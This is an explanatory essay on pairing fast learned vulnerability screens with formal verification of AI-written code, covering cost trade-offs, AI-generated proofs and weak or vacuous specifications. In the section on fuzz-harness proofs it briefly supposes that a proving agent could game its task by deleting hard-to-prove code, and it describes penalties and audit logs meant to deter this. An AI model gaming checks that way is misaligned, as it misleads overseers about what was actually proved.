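# Learned screens before formal verification of AI-written code: what they save and what they miss

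## What are the two tools, and how does the design join them?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program obeys a stated rule on every input, while testing covers only the inputs that are tried. Verification tools are now in routine industrial use. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs on every code change to Firecracker, the software that keeps customers' programs apart on Amazon's Lambda cloud service.

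Formal verification can be slow, and its running time is hard to predict. In *Vulnerability Detection*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2025) ran the verification tool ESBMC on two small C programs. It cleared one in 0.73 seconds. The other contains a loop of a billion iterations, and they estimated that verifying it would take 12.7 hours. Anyone who wants proofs about code written by a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits software) faces this uncertainty for every function. One proposed design, *screen-then-verify*, first runs a fast learned classifier, the *screen*, and then verifies only the code that the screen flags as suspect.

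### The sound checker

A *sound checker* is a tool that never accepts code that breaks the stated property, within its model of the machine and its stated bounds. The *property* is the precise rule, such as "no write outside an array". The *specification* is the formal statement of that rule together with the assumptions under which it must hold. Here is a function to check:

```c
void put(unsigned i, int v) {
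    static int a[8];
    if (i <= 8)
        a[i] = v;
}
```

The array has eight cells, numbered 0 to 7. The programmer wrote `<=` but meant `<`, so a call with `i` equal to 8 writes just past the end. C does not check array bounds as a program runs, so a test that tries 8 may well pass even though it writes to neighbouring memory.

CBMC, a widely used checker for C, starts by finding each array access and attaching an assertion to it, as Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *The C Bounded Model Checker*, explain. For `put` the assertion is that `i` is less than 8 whenever the write happens. (The lower bound takes care of itself, since an unsigned number cannot be negative.) The next step turns code and property into logic. In the notation of Cordeiro, Fischer and Marques-Silva (2009), in *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software*, the code becomes a set of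 constraints C and the property a formula P:

- C: g = (i ≤ 8), a₁ = store(a₀, i, v), a₂ = (a₁ if g, otherwise a₀)
- P: if g, then i < 8
- Query: can C and not-P both be true?

The symbol g records whether the program enters the branch. The expression store(a₀, i, v) is a copy of the array a₀ in which cell i holds v. Every assignment gets a new name because a variable in logic, unlike one in C, cannot change its value.

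The query goes to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Not-P requires g to be true and i to be at least 8. C makes g true only when i is at most 8. So i = 8 satisfies both, and the checker translates that solution into a *counterexample*, a step-by-step run of the program that ends in the bad write. If the programmer corrects `<=` to `<`, the query requires i to be both below 8 and at least 8. The solver reports that no such value exists, which is a proof covering every value of `i` and `v`, obtained without running the function.

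A run can also end *undecided*, when the checker hits a timeout or an error before it reaches a proof or a counterexample. The 2026 Competition on Software Verification gave each run 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory, according to Beyer and Strejček's *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*. In the 2024 contest, an undecided run scored zero points, according to the scoring table in Beyer's *Software Verification and Witness Validation*. Runs on AI-written code can end undecided too. *Decalage* (2026) ran ESBMC on such code function by function and needed the verdicts "timeout" and "unsupported" as well as "verified" and "violation". "Unsupported" was for functions that ESBMC's C++ front end could not process.

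Soundness covers only the properties that the tool is asked to check. Kroening and his co-authors run CBMC on a short absolute-value function with no property checks enabled, and it prints "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" after checking nothing. With the overflow check enabled, it finds that the input −2,147,483,648 breaks the function, because 2,147,483,648 does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer. Delmas and colleagues warn that a proof can also be meaningless if the specification assumes something false, because any assertion then passes.

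A checker must also model the machine's arithmetic correctly. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example that two positive numbers have a positive sum. This is true of mathematical integers but false of fixed-width machine integers, which can overflow, so a checker that models the wrong kind can prove something false about the program. A sound checker may still reject safe code. In the *Decalage* experiment, most of the violations ESBMC reported were in its own simplified models of the C++ library, not in the generated code. The competition's organisers treat a wrong proof as the worse error, deducting 32 points for it and 16 for a false alarm.

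### Three routes to a proof

*Abstract interpretation* replaces exact values with a simpler description that is guaranteed to include them all, such as a range. At the write in the faulty `put`, the range of `i` is 0 to 8, which goes past the end of the array. In the corrected version the range is 0 to 7, so the write stays within the array on every run. The method can raise false alarms. For a signed `i` between 0 and 8, the index `i - i` is always 0, but an analysis that tracks only ranges computes −8 to 8 and reports a possible error. ESBMC uses this kind of range analysis to narrow the space that the solver must search (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026, *ESBMC*).

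*Bounded model checking*, the method worked through above, keeps exact values and limits the length of the runs instead. The checker copies out each loop body up to k times and passes the resulting loop-free program to the solver, so it is sound only up to its bound. Kroening and colleagues show a small locking program in which CBMC finds no fault with a bound of one and a real violation with a bound of two. A user can have the tool add an *unwinding assertion*, which checks that no run needs more rounds than the bound allows. If the assertion holds, the bounded result covers every run. If it fails, the result is inconclusive beyond the bound. Without it, a success message may mean only that the tool stopped too early. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), the guide to another checker, applies a strict convention. When no violation turns up, the verdict is TRUE if the bound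 unrolls every loop completely and UNKNOWN otherwise.

*Deductive proof* removes the bound, but someone has to annotate the code with what each function requires and guarantees, and with an *invariant* for each loop, a statement that stays true on every iteration. The tool then tries to prove that the code satisfies these annotations. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), coding agents write both the program and its annotations in Ada/SPARK. Each proof obligation that the prover discharges holds for all inputs, and a failed one produces an error message, often with a counterexample.

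A Firecracker routine computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers in at most 93 rounds. An unrolling bound of 94 is therefore enough in principle, but the formula is so large that Delmas and colleagues got no result within an hour. When they used a loop invariant instead of unrolling, all 202 checks passed in 0.54 seconds. However, they proved only that the answer is positive, because the solver could not establish that it divides both inputs.

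### The screen

The screen is a statistical model and does not prove anything about the code. It is trained on *labelled code*, a large collection of functions each marked safe or unsafe. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, describe the usual way to get labels with little effort. Researchers collect records of programmers' fixes for known security flaws, then label each changed function unsafe before the fix and safe after it. Training adjusts the model until its output separates the two groups as well as it can. Some of these models are small. SecureFalcon, a classifier that Tihanyi and colleagues single out, has 121 million parameters.

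A checker works on one exact property, whereas the labels in PrimeVul, the dataset that Ding's group built, cover 140 categories of weakness. A model trained on those labels learns something closer to whether code resembles code that people later had to fix. A team could narrow this mismatch by training the model on a checker's own verdicts, but its output would still be an estimate.

That output is a score, say between 0 and 1. The screen flags every function that scores at or above a chosen *threshold* and passes the others. The survey *Direction for Detection* (2024) describes such yes-or-no classification as the standard set-up in the field. Four counts describe the result: unsafe functions flagged (true positives, TP), unsafe functions passed (false negatives, FN), safe functions flagged (false positives, FP) and safe functions passed (true negatives, TN). The measures below are calculated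 from these counts, and *VulDeePecker* (2018), an early deep-learning detector, was scored on the first three.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of unsafe functions that the screen flags |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of safe functions that the screen flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged functions that are unsafe |
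| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all | share of all functions that are unsafe before screening |

A *miss* is a false negative, an unsafe function that the screen does not flag, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is a poor measure here. Ding and co-authors point out that most code is not vulnerable, so a model that never flags anything can have very high accuracy.

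Moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms. Suppose two unsafe functions score 0.85 and 0.40, and three safe ones score 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. A threshold of 0.60 flags only the first unsafe function, so it produces one miss and no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.35 catches both unsafe functions but also flags the safe one that scored 0.55. No threshold classifies all five correctly, because that safe function scores higher than the unsafe one at 0.40. Better training can reduce this overlap.

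*AEGIS* (2026) considers the extreme case of a screen that flags everything. On a test set of 435 vulnerable functions and 435 repaired ones, such a screen has perfect recall, a precision of one half, and a false positive rate of 100%, which the paper calls useless in practice. That is fair if a programmer has to review the alarms, but if they go to a sound checker, flagging everything just means verifying all the code.

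*D2A* (2021) chose its threshold by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold and taking the point nearest to the ideal corner, where recall is 100% and there are no false alarms. Ding and colleagues instead cap the false positive rate, for example at 0.5%, and measure how many vulnerable functions are missed. Both rules come from work in which the main worry was too many false alarms. False alarms are less of a concern for a screen in front of a checker, because they use up machine time rather than a reviewer's patience.

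### The pipeline

Joined together, the tools work like this:

1. The coding agent submits a function.
2. The screen computes a score from the function's text and compares it with the threshold.
3. If the score falls below the threshold, the function goes straight into the codebase.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, the sound checker runs on the function and its specification.
5. A proof lets the function in. A counterexample sends it back for repair. An undecided run needs a rule of its own, such as refusal, a longer run or human review.

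In step 3, the design accepts unflagged code without a proof. When the screen flags a safe function by mistake, the checker will usually prove it safe with one run. But if the screen misses an unsafe function, no later step examines it, and the checker's soundness doesn't help because the checker never receives the code. The design can therefore save money only if the checks it avoids cost more than the screening, and a clean result for a whole batch is a weaker guarantee than a proof for every function in it.

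### A running example

In this example, a coding agent has written 10,000 functions, of which 2% are unsafe. The screen has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. Screening takes 1 second per function, and a formal check takes 100 seconds. For simplicity, the example assumes that every formal check reaches a decision.

| | Flagged, then checked | Passed unchecked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
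| Unsafe | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The *flagged share*, the fraction of all functions that the screen sends to the checker, is 11.6%. With prevalence p, recall r and false positive rate f, it equals p·r + (1 − p)·f, which here is 0.018 + 0.098. Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged functions are unsafe, a precision of about 16%, so most of the checker's work is on safe code. Precision is low because unsafe functions are rare. On a test set split evenly between safe and unsafe code, the same screen would have a precision of 90%.

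The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy, but the prevalence and checking time are not far from published figures. PrimeVul contains 235,768 functions, of which 6,968, or about 3%, are vulnerable, though the dataset was assembled from security fixes and may not match the rate in everyday code. The 2026 verification competition used nine years of processor time on 1,069,940 runs, or roughly 265 seconds a run, with many different tools attempting the benchmark tasks.

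## When does the screen save money?

Take a batch of n functions. Screening one takes s seconds, formally checking one takes v seconds on average, and f now stands for the flagged share. Verifying everything takes n·v seconds. The screen-then-verify design runs the screen on all n functions and the checker on f·n of them, which takes n·s + f·n·v seconds, or n(s + f·v). That is less than n·v when

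s < (1 − f)·v

In the running example, s is 1 second, v is 100 seconds and f is 0.116. The design takes 10,000 × (1 + 11.6) = 126,000 seconds, compared with 1,000,000 seconds for checking everything. It would still save time if screening took any less than 88.4 seconds per function. A one-second screen saves nothing if the average check takes less than about 1.13 seconds.

The design costs s/v + f times as much as checking everything, which here is 0.01 + 0.116. A faster screen lowers only the first term. Even a free screen would leave 11.6% of the checking bill, so once the screen is much faster than the checker, the cost depends almost entirely on how much the screen flags.

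### Higher recall usually means more checks

When 2% of functions are unsafe, correct flags cover at most 2% of all functions. Any other functions the screen flags are safe, and lowering the threshold to raise recall usually flags more of those too.

*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) compares a trained detector, VulnLens, with general language models on 526 functions from PrimeVul, about half of them vulnerable. The last two columns of the table below apply the measured rates to the running example, keeping the screening time at one second.

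| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Flagged share at 2% prevalence | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 8.5% | 9.2% | 102,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.8% | 17.3% | 18.0% | 190,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.1% | 28.5% | 29.4% | 304,000 |
| VulnLens | 82.3% | 31.5% | 32.5% | 335,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 617,000 |

These are different models rather than one model at five thresholds, but the pattern is the same. Going from 45.5% to 95.1% recall multiplies the total time by six. Flagging a large share of functions doesn't guarantee high recall, either. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small models at a fixed threshold, and one flagged 19% of the safe functions but only 17% of the vulnerable ones.

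### The flagged functions may be the slow ones

The condition so far assumes that flagged functions take as long to check as the rest, but checking times are very uneven. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) reran 2,005 existing proof set-ups for CBMC and Kani from 24 open-source projects. The median run took 0.62 seconds, but 109 set-ups did not finish within the main limits of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory. The whole collection took 25.5 machine-hours, including compilation and coverage measurement, and extended runs added 18.6 machine-hours.

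So v has to be the mean, not the median. Those 25.5 hours average about 46 seconds for each of the 2,005 set-ups. A one-second screen would take longer than checking the typical function in this collection, so any saving has to come from the few slow ones. A team could check every function for a few seconds first, then screen only those still unfinished. However, people chose these functions for verification and may have avoided the hardest, so an agent's whole output could have a different mix of fast and slow checks.

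If the screen tends to flag the slow functions, f in the cost condition must be the share of total *checking time* that flagged functions take up. If the 1,160 flagged functions in the running example take up half of that time, the design takes 10,000 + 500,000 = 510,000 seconds, about four times the earlier figure. Flagged functions would then take an average of 431 seconds each to check, and unflagged ones 57.

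Learned screens may tend to flag the functions that take longer to verify. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, sorted PrimeVul's training functions into five groups by length and found that 0.27% of the shortest group were vulnerable, against 9.38% of the longest. Detectors trained on such data learn to associate length with vulnerability, and adding comments to a function can raise its score even though comments don't change how it runs. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, trained a classifier on 23 simple counts, including the number and nesting of loops, and it did about as well as the best language model they tested. When they changed a count, the language models' predictions tended to shift with it. Loops also add to the work of a bounded model checker, which has to unroll them.

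It is unclear how strong the tilt would be. In the curve that Kolyakov and colleagues fitted for CBMC, checking time rises roughly 17-fold when the number of covered lines rises tenfold. But line counts explained only 27% of the variation, and checking times for set-ups covering similar amounts of code differed by up to a factor of 10,000. The figure of one half is an assumption, because none of these three studies ran a screen and a checker on the same functions.

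### Work that skipping functions does not remove

Teams pay for people's time as well as machine time, because someone has to write the specifications. In the collection Kolyakov and colleagues studied, 63% of the set-ups include assumptions about the inputs, 54% set explicit loop bounds, and 31% replace at least one called function with a simpler model or a contract. A team could put off some of this work until the screen flags a function. It can't do that with the parts that many proofs share, such as a model of the operating system or the network, because they have to be written in full for the first flagged function that needs them.

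Let K be the time this shared work takes, in the same units as checking time. The two totals become K + n·v and K + n(s + f·v). The screen saves the same amount of time as before, but a smaller share of the total. If K is 1,000,000 seconds in the running example, the totals are 2,000,000 and 1,126,000 seconds, so the screen saves 44% instead of 87%.

Contracts can also raise the real flagged share above what the screen's error rates predict, because they can require the team to check functions the screen skipped. When a checker verifies a function that calls another, it can rely on the called function's contract instead of reading its code, but this is sound only if the called function has passed its own check against that contract. About half of the 1,456 function models in the collection are verified contracts of this kind.

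### Camporese and Massacci's version of the condition

Camporese and Massacci (2025), in *Using ML filters to help automated vulnerability repairs*, derived a similar condition for software that repairs known vulnerabilities. A repair tool generates many candidate patches and keeps those that pass a test suite. Testing is slow because each patch requires building and running the program. They proposed using a learned model to discard patches that look bad before testing, and spending the time saved on trying more candidates. They treated generating a patch as free, since a filter that isn't worth using under that assumption won't be worth using when patches cost something to generate.

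Let g be the share of candidate patches that are good, R the share of good patches that the filter keeps, and P the share of kept patches that are good. The filter takes s seconds per patch and the tests take v. The pipeline handles n candidates without the filter and n + d with it. The filter has to meet two requirements.

The first is that at least as many good patches come out at the end. If the tests accept a share T of the good patches they receive, this means

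T·g·n ≤ T·R·g·(n + d)

T and g cancel, leaving n/(n + d) ≤ R, which rearranges to the first inequality:

d/n ≥ 1/R − 1

A filter that keeps 95% of good patches therefore needs at least 5.26% more candidates to make up for those it throws away.

The second requirement is that the pipeline takes no longer than before. The filter examines all n + d candidates and keeps R·g·(n + d)/P of them for testing, so

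v·n ≥ (s + v·R·g/P)·(n + d)

Dividing by n + d gives s ≤ v·(n/(n + d) − R·g/P). The first requirement means that n/(n + d) can be at most R. Substituting R gives the most generous limit on screening time, which is the second inequality:

s ≤ v·(R/P)·(P − g)

P has to exceed g, so the patches that pass the filter must include a higher share of good ones than the generator produced. The inequality is similar to the cost condition above. R·g/P is the share of candidates that go on to the tests, which corresponds to f, so the limit can be written as s ≤ (R − f)·v. This limit has R where the earlier condition has 1 because the pipeline must spend time replacing the good patches that the filter discarded.

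To calculate the limits, Camporese and Massacci used published scores for vulnerability detectors, reversed so that "vulnerable" meant "discard". They set g at about 38% because 30 of the 78 patches in an earlier repair study were correct. For v they used the running times of test suites in Vul4J, a benchmark of Java vulnerabilities. The table gives some of the resulting limits in seconds per patch, which include any time needed to prepare the code for the model.

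| Detector | Fastest quarter of suites (up to 9.17 s) | Median (27.04 s) | Third quartile (74.5 s) | Mean (337.83 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 5.67 | 16.9 | 46.1 | 209 |
| VulDeePecker | 5.23 | 15.6 | 42.5 | 193 |
| VulDeePecker, tested on the ReVeal dataset | 4.70 | 14.0 | 38.2 | 173 |
| CodeJIT FastRGCN | 3.67 | 11.0 | 29.8 | 135 |

So LineVul, the best of the detectors, had to classify a patch in under 5.67 seconds to be worth running before the fastest quarter of test suites. Even a perfect detector (P = R = 1) would have a limit of only about 5.69 seconds, because the tests must still run on the 38% of patches that are good.

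One survey of the literature found only one complete running time, 156 seconds for VulDeePecker. The other papers either gave no time or left out the time needed to convert the code into the model's input format. By the survey's calculation, running VulDeePecker first saves time only if the tests that follow take more than 4.56 minutes. The survey concluded that current models may not be effective as filters.

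Two problems with the calculation matter to anyone reusing it. First, it sets the mean aside because a few very slow suites inflate it, but the total time for a batch depends on the mean. Using the mean, VulDeePecker's 156 seconds falls within its limit of 193. Second, the limits are too generous because precision depends on prevalence, as the running example showed. The calculation takes values of P from datasets in which 50% to 94% of the code was safe and applies them to a pool in which 38% of patches are good. Recalculating P for that pool from each detector's recall and false positive rate lowers LineVul's limit from 5.67 to about 4.9 seconds, and VulDeePecker's limit with its ReVeal scores from 4.70 to under 0.2 seconds. On ReVeal, VulDeePecker flagged 14% of the vulnerable code and 11% of the safe code, so as a filter it would do little better than discarding patches at random.

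The repair filter resembles screen-then-verify, but its errors have different consequences. It discards suspect patches, and every patch it keeps still goes through the tests. If it discards a good patch, the generator has to produce another, and if it keeps a bad one, the tests run once more than necessary, but no untested patch gets through. A screen that accepts whatever it does not flag has no such backstop, and the cost condition has no term for a miss. By that condition alone, the threshold with the lowest total time in the running example, 10,000 seconds, is one that flags nothing. The condition can therefore rule a screen out, but it can't show where to set the threshold.

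### Screening times since then

All the detectors in that calculation predate 2025, and screens have become much faster. *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) reports times for language models that mark functions before a slower analysis. Across 14,626 functions, cloud models took 0.28 to 0.99 seconds per function and local models took 0.75 to 3.46 seconds. In *Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026), models trained specifically for detection ran ten to a hundred times faster than prompted language models.

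Preparing the input can still take longer than running the model. On the OpenSSL library, De Wachter and colleagues needed 25 to 63 seconds for 278 model decisions, depending on the hardware, but about 268 seconds for the ordinary program analysis that selected the candidates. VulnLens takes 1.39 seconds per function once another model has written seven explanations of the code. Generating these for a new function takes about 6.27 minutes on one local GPU, or costs $0.26 with GPT-5.4. Code an agent has just written is always new, so in the running example, preparing a function for the screen locally would take almost four times as long as proving it safe.

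In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) timed the whole process from raw code. Their detector reads a language model's internal activations instead of waiting for it to write an answer, and takes 0.88 to 1.33 seconds per function. That time includes gathering context from the surrounding code but excludes writing a description of the project's likely threats, which other models do once in advance. Agent-based detectors, which call a model many times per function, took 108 to 5,614 seconds in the same comparison, longer than the check they would be meant to avoid in the running example.

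At these speeds, the limiting factor is accuracy. The most accurate single-model version of REVA has an accuracy of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. Its test set contains equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, so its recall must be 60%. In the running example, it would flag about 40% of all functions, for a total of 417,000 seconds. If it filtered patches before 9.17-second tests, with P recalculated as above, its limit would be about 1.14 seconds, but it takes 1.33 seconds. Two slightly less accurate versions would be just under the limit. This comparison is only illustrative, because REVA's scores come from C and C++ code and the test times come from Java.

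Screening and checking may also cost different amounts per second. Lbath and Amini put this version's cost at $1.30 per 1,000 functions on a rented GPU, or $13 for the batch of 10,000. Screening the batch would avoid about 596,000 seconds (166 hours) of checking on one processor core. The screen therefore saves money only if a core costs more than about 8 cents an hour. Cores often rent for less than that, so a screen 75 times faster than the checker could still lose money.

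## What does it cost now to verify everything, and what does that leave unproved?

The seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, took about 2 person-years to write and 20 to verify, as Lim, Tu and colleagues recount in *Pre-QED* (2026). Its proof was about 200,000 lines long, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

At that price nobody could verify everything a coding agent writes, so a team would need a way to choose what to prove. By October 2026 the price had fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's AI model, Claude, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported that Anthropic worked with Theorem,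 a formal-methods company, and said the project took a few weeks.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. To fuzz a library, its developers write a *fuzz harness*, a short function that takes a string of bytes and uses it to call the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already runs such harnesses for many open-source libraries. Anthropic and Theorem reused them as specifications, so they did not have to ask any developer to write one. Lim and colleagues, who work on fuzzing themselves, describe the steps:

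1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors. For C and C++ code, the compiler also adds *sanitizers*, extra checks that turn a silent memory error into a crash.
2. The pipeline combines this program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process. It then generates a theorem, which states in essence that the fuzz test always passes. No part of the theorem is written by hand.
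3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs, and Rocq's *kernel*, the small core that checks each step, accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The pipeline generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

In the `put` example, a sanitizer would stop the program when `i` is 8. A proof that the program never crashes therefore rules out that write for every call the harness can make.

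In the fourth step, an agent could "repair" a program by removing whatever was hard to prove. To discourage this, the pipeline penalises patches and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. It also logs every patch for audit.

The theorem requires that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory-safety violation or a failed assertion, whatever the modelled operating system returns and however it lays out memory. The 64 MB limit is a setting, and raising it means regenerating the theorem and repeating the proof. Some harnesses test for more than crashes, for example by compressing the input, decompressing it and checking that the result matches the original. The proof then also covers that property.

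Claude did this for 239 harnesses, or entry points, across the 123 libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, three times as many as seL4's. The two are hard to compare because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of the new theorems show that the code doesn't crash. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach.

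Rocq's kernel checks the 180 million lines, so nobody has to read them. People still have to trust a much smaller set of things: the harness, the exact theorem, the models of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq itself, and the computer that runs it.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so this kind of checker can leave code undecided too. Lim and colleagues say the improvements needed before verification becomes as routine as fuzzing include lower token costs (less text for the model to process and generate) and the reuse of proofs between libraries that share code.

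The machine model covers only single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget on RISC-V, whereas most servers and laptops use x86 or ARM. Compiling the same source for x86 produces different machine code, so the RISC-V proof does not carry over.

Other teams are extending the method to those processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 30, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers a Linux process from start to finish. The process runs a statically linked 64-bit x86 program, and the proof includes the C library, glibc. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind, and notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V.

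*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes proofs about the code that implements the Signal messaging protocol, compiled for 64-bit ARM. The proofs go beyond the absence of crashes and establish properties such as authentication and forward secrecy, which keeps old messages secret if an attacker later steals a key. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor semantics. The prover agents worked autonomously, but people guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

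### How often AI provers succeed

Those projects chose their own targets, so benchmarks give a better idea of how often a prover succeeds on a fixed set of problems. The 2026 benchmark results vary widely.

CLEVER has 161 small programming problems for Lean, another language for machine-checked proofs. For each problem, an AI system reads a description in English, writes a formal specification, and must prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. The system then writes the program and proves that the program satisfies the reference specification. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best systems completed 1 of the 161 problems within a ten-minute limit.

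In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three newer coding agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. By the same end-to-end criterion, the agents completed up to 59 of the benchmark's problems. Many failures came from faults in the benchmark. Where the reference specification was sound, the agents wrote a program and proved it correct in 67.9% to 92.3% of cases.

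VeriContest is much harder. It consists of competitive programming problems in Rust, and Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, cite a success rate of 5.51% for GPT-5.5 on the 687 problems taken from LeetCode, a site for coding practice. Their own system, VCG, reached 7.79%. The two figures are not a fair race, since the systems had different budgets and different chances to repair their work. VCG's results are more useful for showing where attempts fail:

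| Stage | Attempts remaining | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Started (10 per problem) | 6,870 | 100% |
| Every component formally verified | 1,545 | 22.5% |
| Also passed hidden tests | 1,316 | 19.2% |
| Also passed the benchmark's checks on the specification | 535 | 7.8% |

More than three quarters of the attempts did not produce a complete proof, so finding proofs is still an obstacle on problems like these. But of the programs that VCG proved and that also passed the tests, 59% failed the last stage. That stage checks whether the precondition matches the reference and whether the postcondition (what the function promises about its result) rejects wrong answers.

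Both benchmarks require proof that a function computes the right answer, which usually takes more work than proving that it stays within array bounds. So the rates are a poor guide to how often a bounded checker decides whether a memory-safety property holds.

### A proof about one way of using a library

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*, a post from a verification company, that the bottleneck has moved from proving to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Lim and colleagues make the same argument about the Anthropic and Theorem proofs, and give an example of a library that still has a bug despite a correct proof about it.

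Their invented library reads data from a stream. The read function should never copy more bytes than *remain*, but by mistake it limits the request to the stream's *total* length. The fuzz harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. Nothing has been consumed before that read, so the remaining length equals the total length and the mistake has no effect. A prover can therefore show that this harness never crashes on any input up to 64 MB.

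A client that makes two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte stream triggers the bug. The second read starts at byte 40 and copies 40 bytes, the last 16 from beyond the end of the data. Reading a stream in pieces is ordinary, but the theorem does not cover it because the harness never does it.

The same group measured how much real harnesses leave out in 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public. On average, a harness uses 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs. The figure is 58.0% for zlib, a compression library, and 6.5% for cJSON, a small library that reads and writes JSON. Even these percentages overstate coverage, because a function counts as covered if it appears at all, regardless of call order or arguments.

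The remedy is a *verification harness*, which decodes the input bytes into an arbitrary sequence of calls and skips any call that breaks the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. An AI workflow extracts those rules from the code and documentation and writes the harness. The results cover 89.3% of the functions on average.

When a program makes a fixed sequence of calls, a prover can follow it from beginning to end. When the sequence can be any length, the proof is harder because the prover needs an invariant that holds after every legal call. For the stream library, the invariant is that the current position never passes the end of the data, and the faulty function breaks it. The group has released the harnesses as open challenges for provers.

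They left out two of the most security-critical libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS. Each has more than 2,000 functions, and a harness covering them all would be too large for a person to review properly. An AI system could write one, but an unreviewed harness would be a poor basis for trust.

### Specifications that demand too little

A proof can also be correct and say almost nothing about what the code computes. Vempaty and colleagues separate three ways in which AI-written verified code can fail:

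- **Surface A:** the verifier rejects the proof.
- **Surface B:** the verifier accepts the proof, but what it proves is not tied to the specification.
- **Surface C:** the proof is tied to the specification, but the specification does not capture what the user wanted.

They measured the second with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, where postconditions are written as `ensures` clauses. Their test checks whether at least one `ensures` clause mentions a predicate or function defined in the separate specification file, and takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. They applied the test to a pipeline that other researchers published in 2025, which they rebuilt with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran on three sets of Python problems.

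| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepts | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The bottom row may make the pipeline look worse than it is. A programmer can write a good postcondition directly in the `ensures` clause without naming anything from the specification file, and that postcondition would fail the test. The middle row is stronger evidence of a problem. On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all, so Dafny had no statement about the right answer to prove.

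The prompt is probably the cause. Its worked example has no postcondition and expresses the expected results as runtime tests, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification. Dafny still proved that such programs terminate and are well formed, which includes keeping array accesses within bounds. That is useful to someone who wants only memory safety, but it would badly mislead anyone who takes "verified" to mean "correct".

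The third failure, a specification that is too weak, can occur even when the proof is tied to the specification. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least zero. A function that always returns 0 satisfies it, although the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. VCG rejects any component whose postcondition does not mention the specification, yet 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark. On VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications may not explain all of these failures, because the translation from Dafny to Rust or the tests themselves could also be at fault.

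Contradictory assumptions, which let every assertion pass, are the easiest problem to catch. *KaPilot* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes specifications for the Rust checker Kani. After a successful run, the system adds a postcondition that is always false and runs Kani again. This second run should fail, and if it succeeds, the specification was *vacuous* and the original proof was worthless. Hardware and software engineers have known about this problem for decades, and commercial model checkers now test for vacuity as standard, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026).

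### Specifications that are wrong

No such quick test exists for a specification that is satisfiable and precise but describes the wrong behaviour. Sosso and colleagues found errors in the reference specifications of 80 of the 161 problems in CLEVER, a published benchmark. People had written these specifications, for functions small enough to describe in a few lines of English. The benchmark's creators reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

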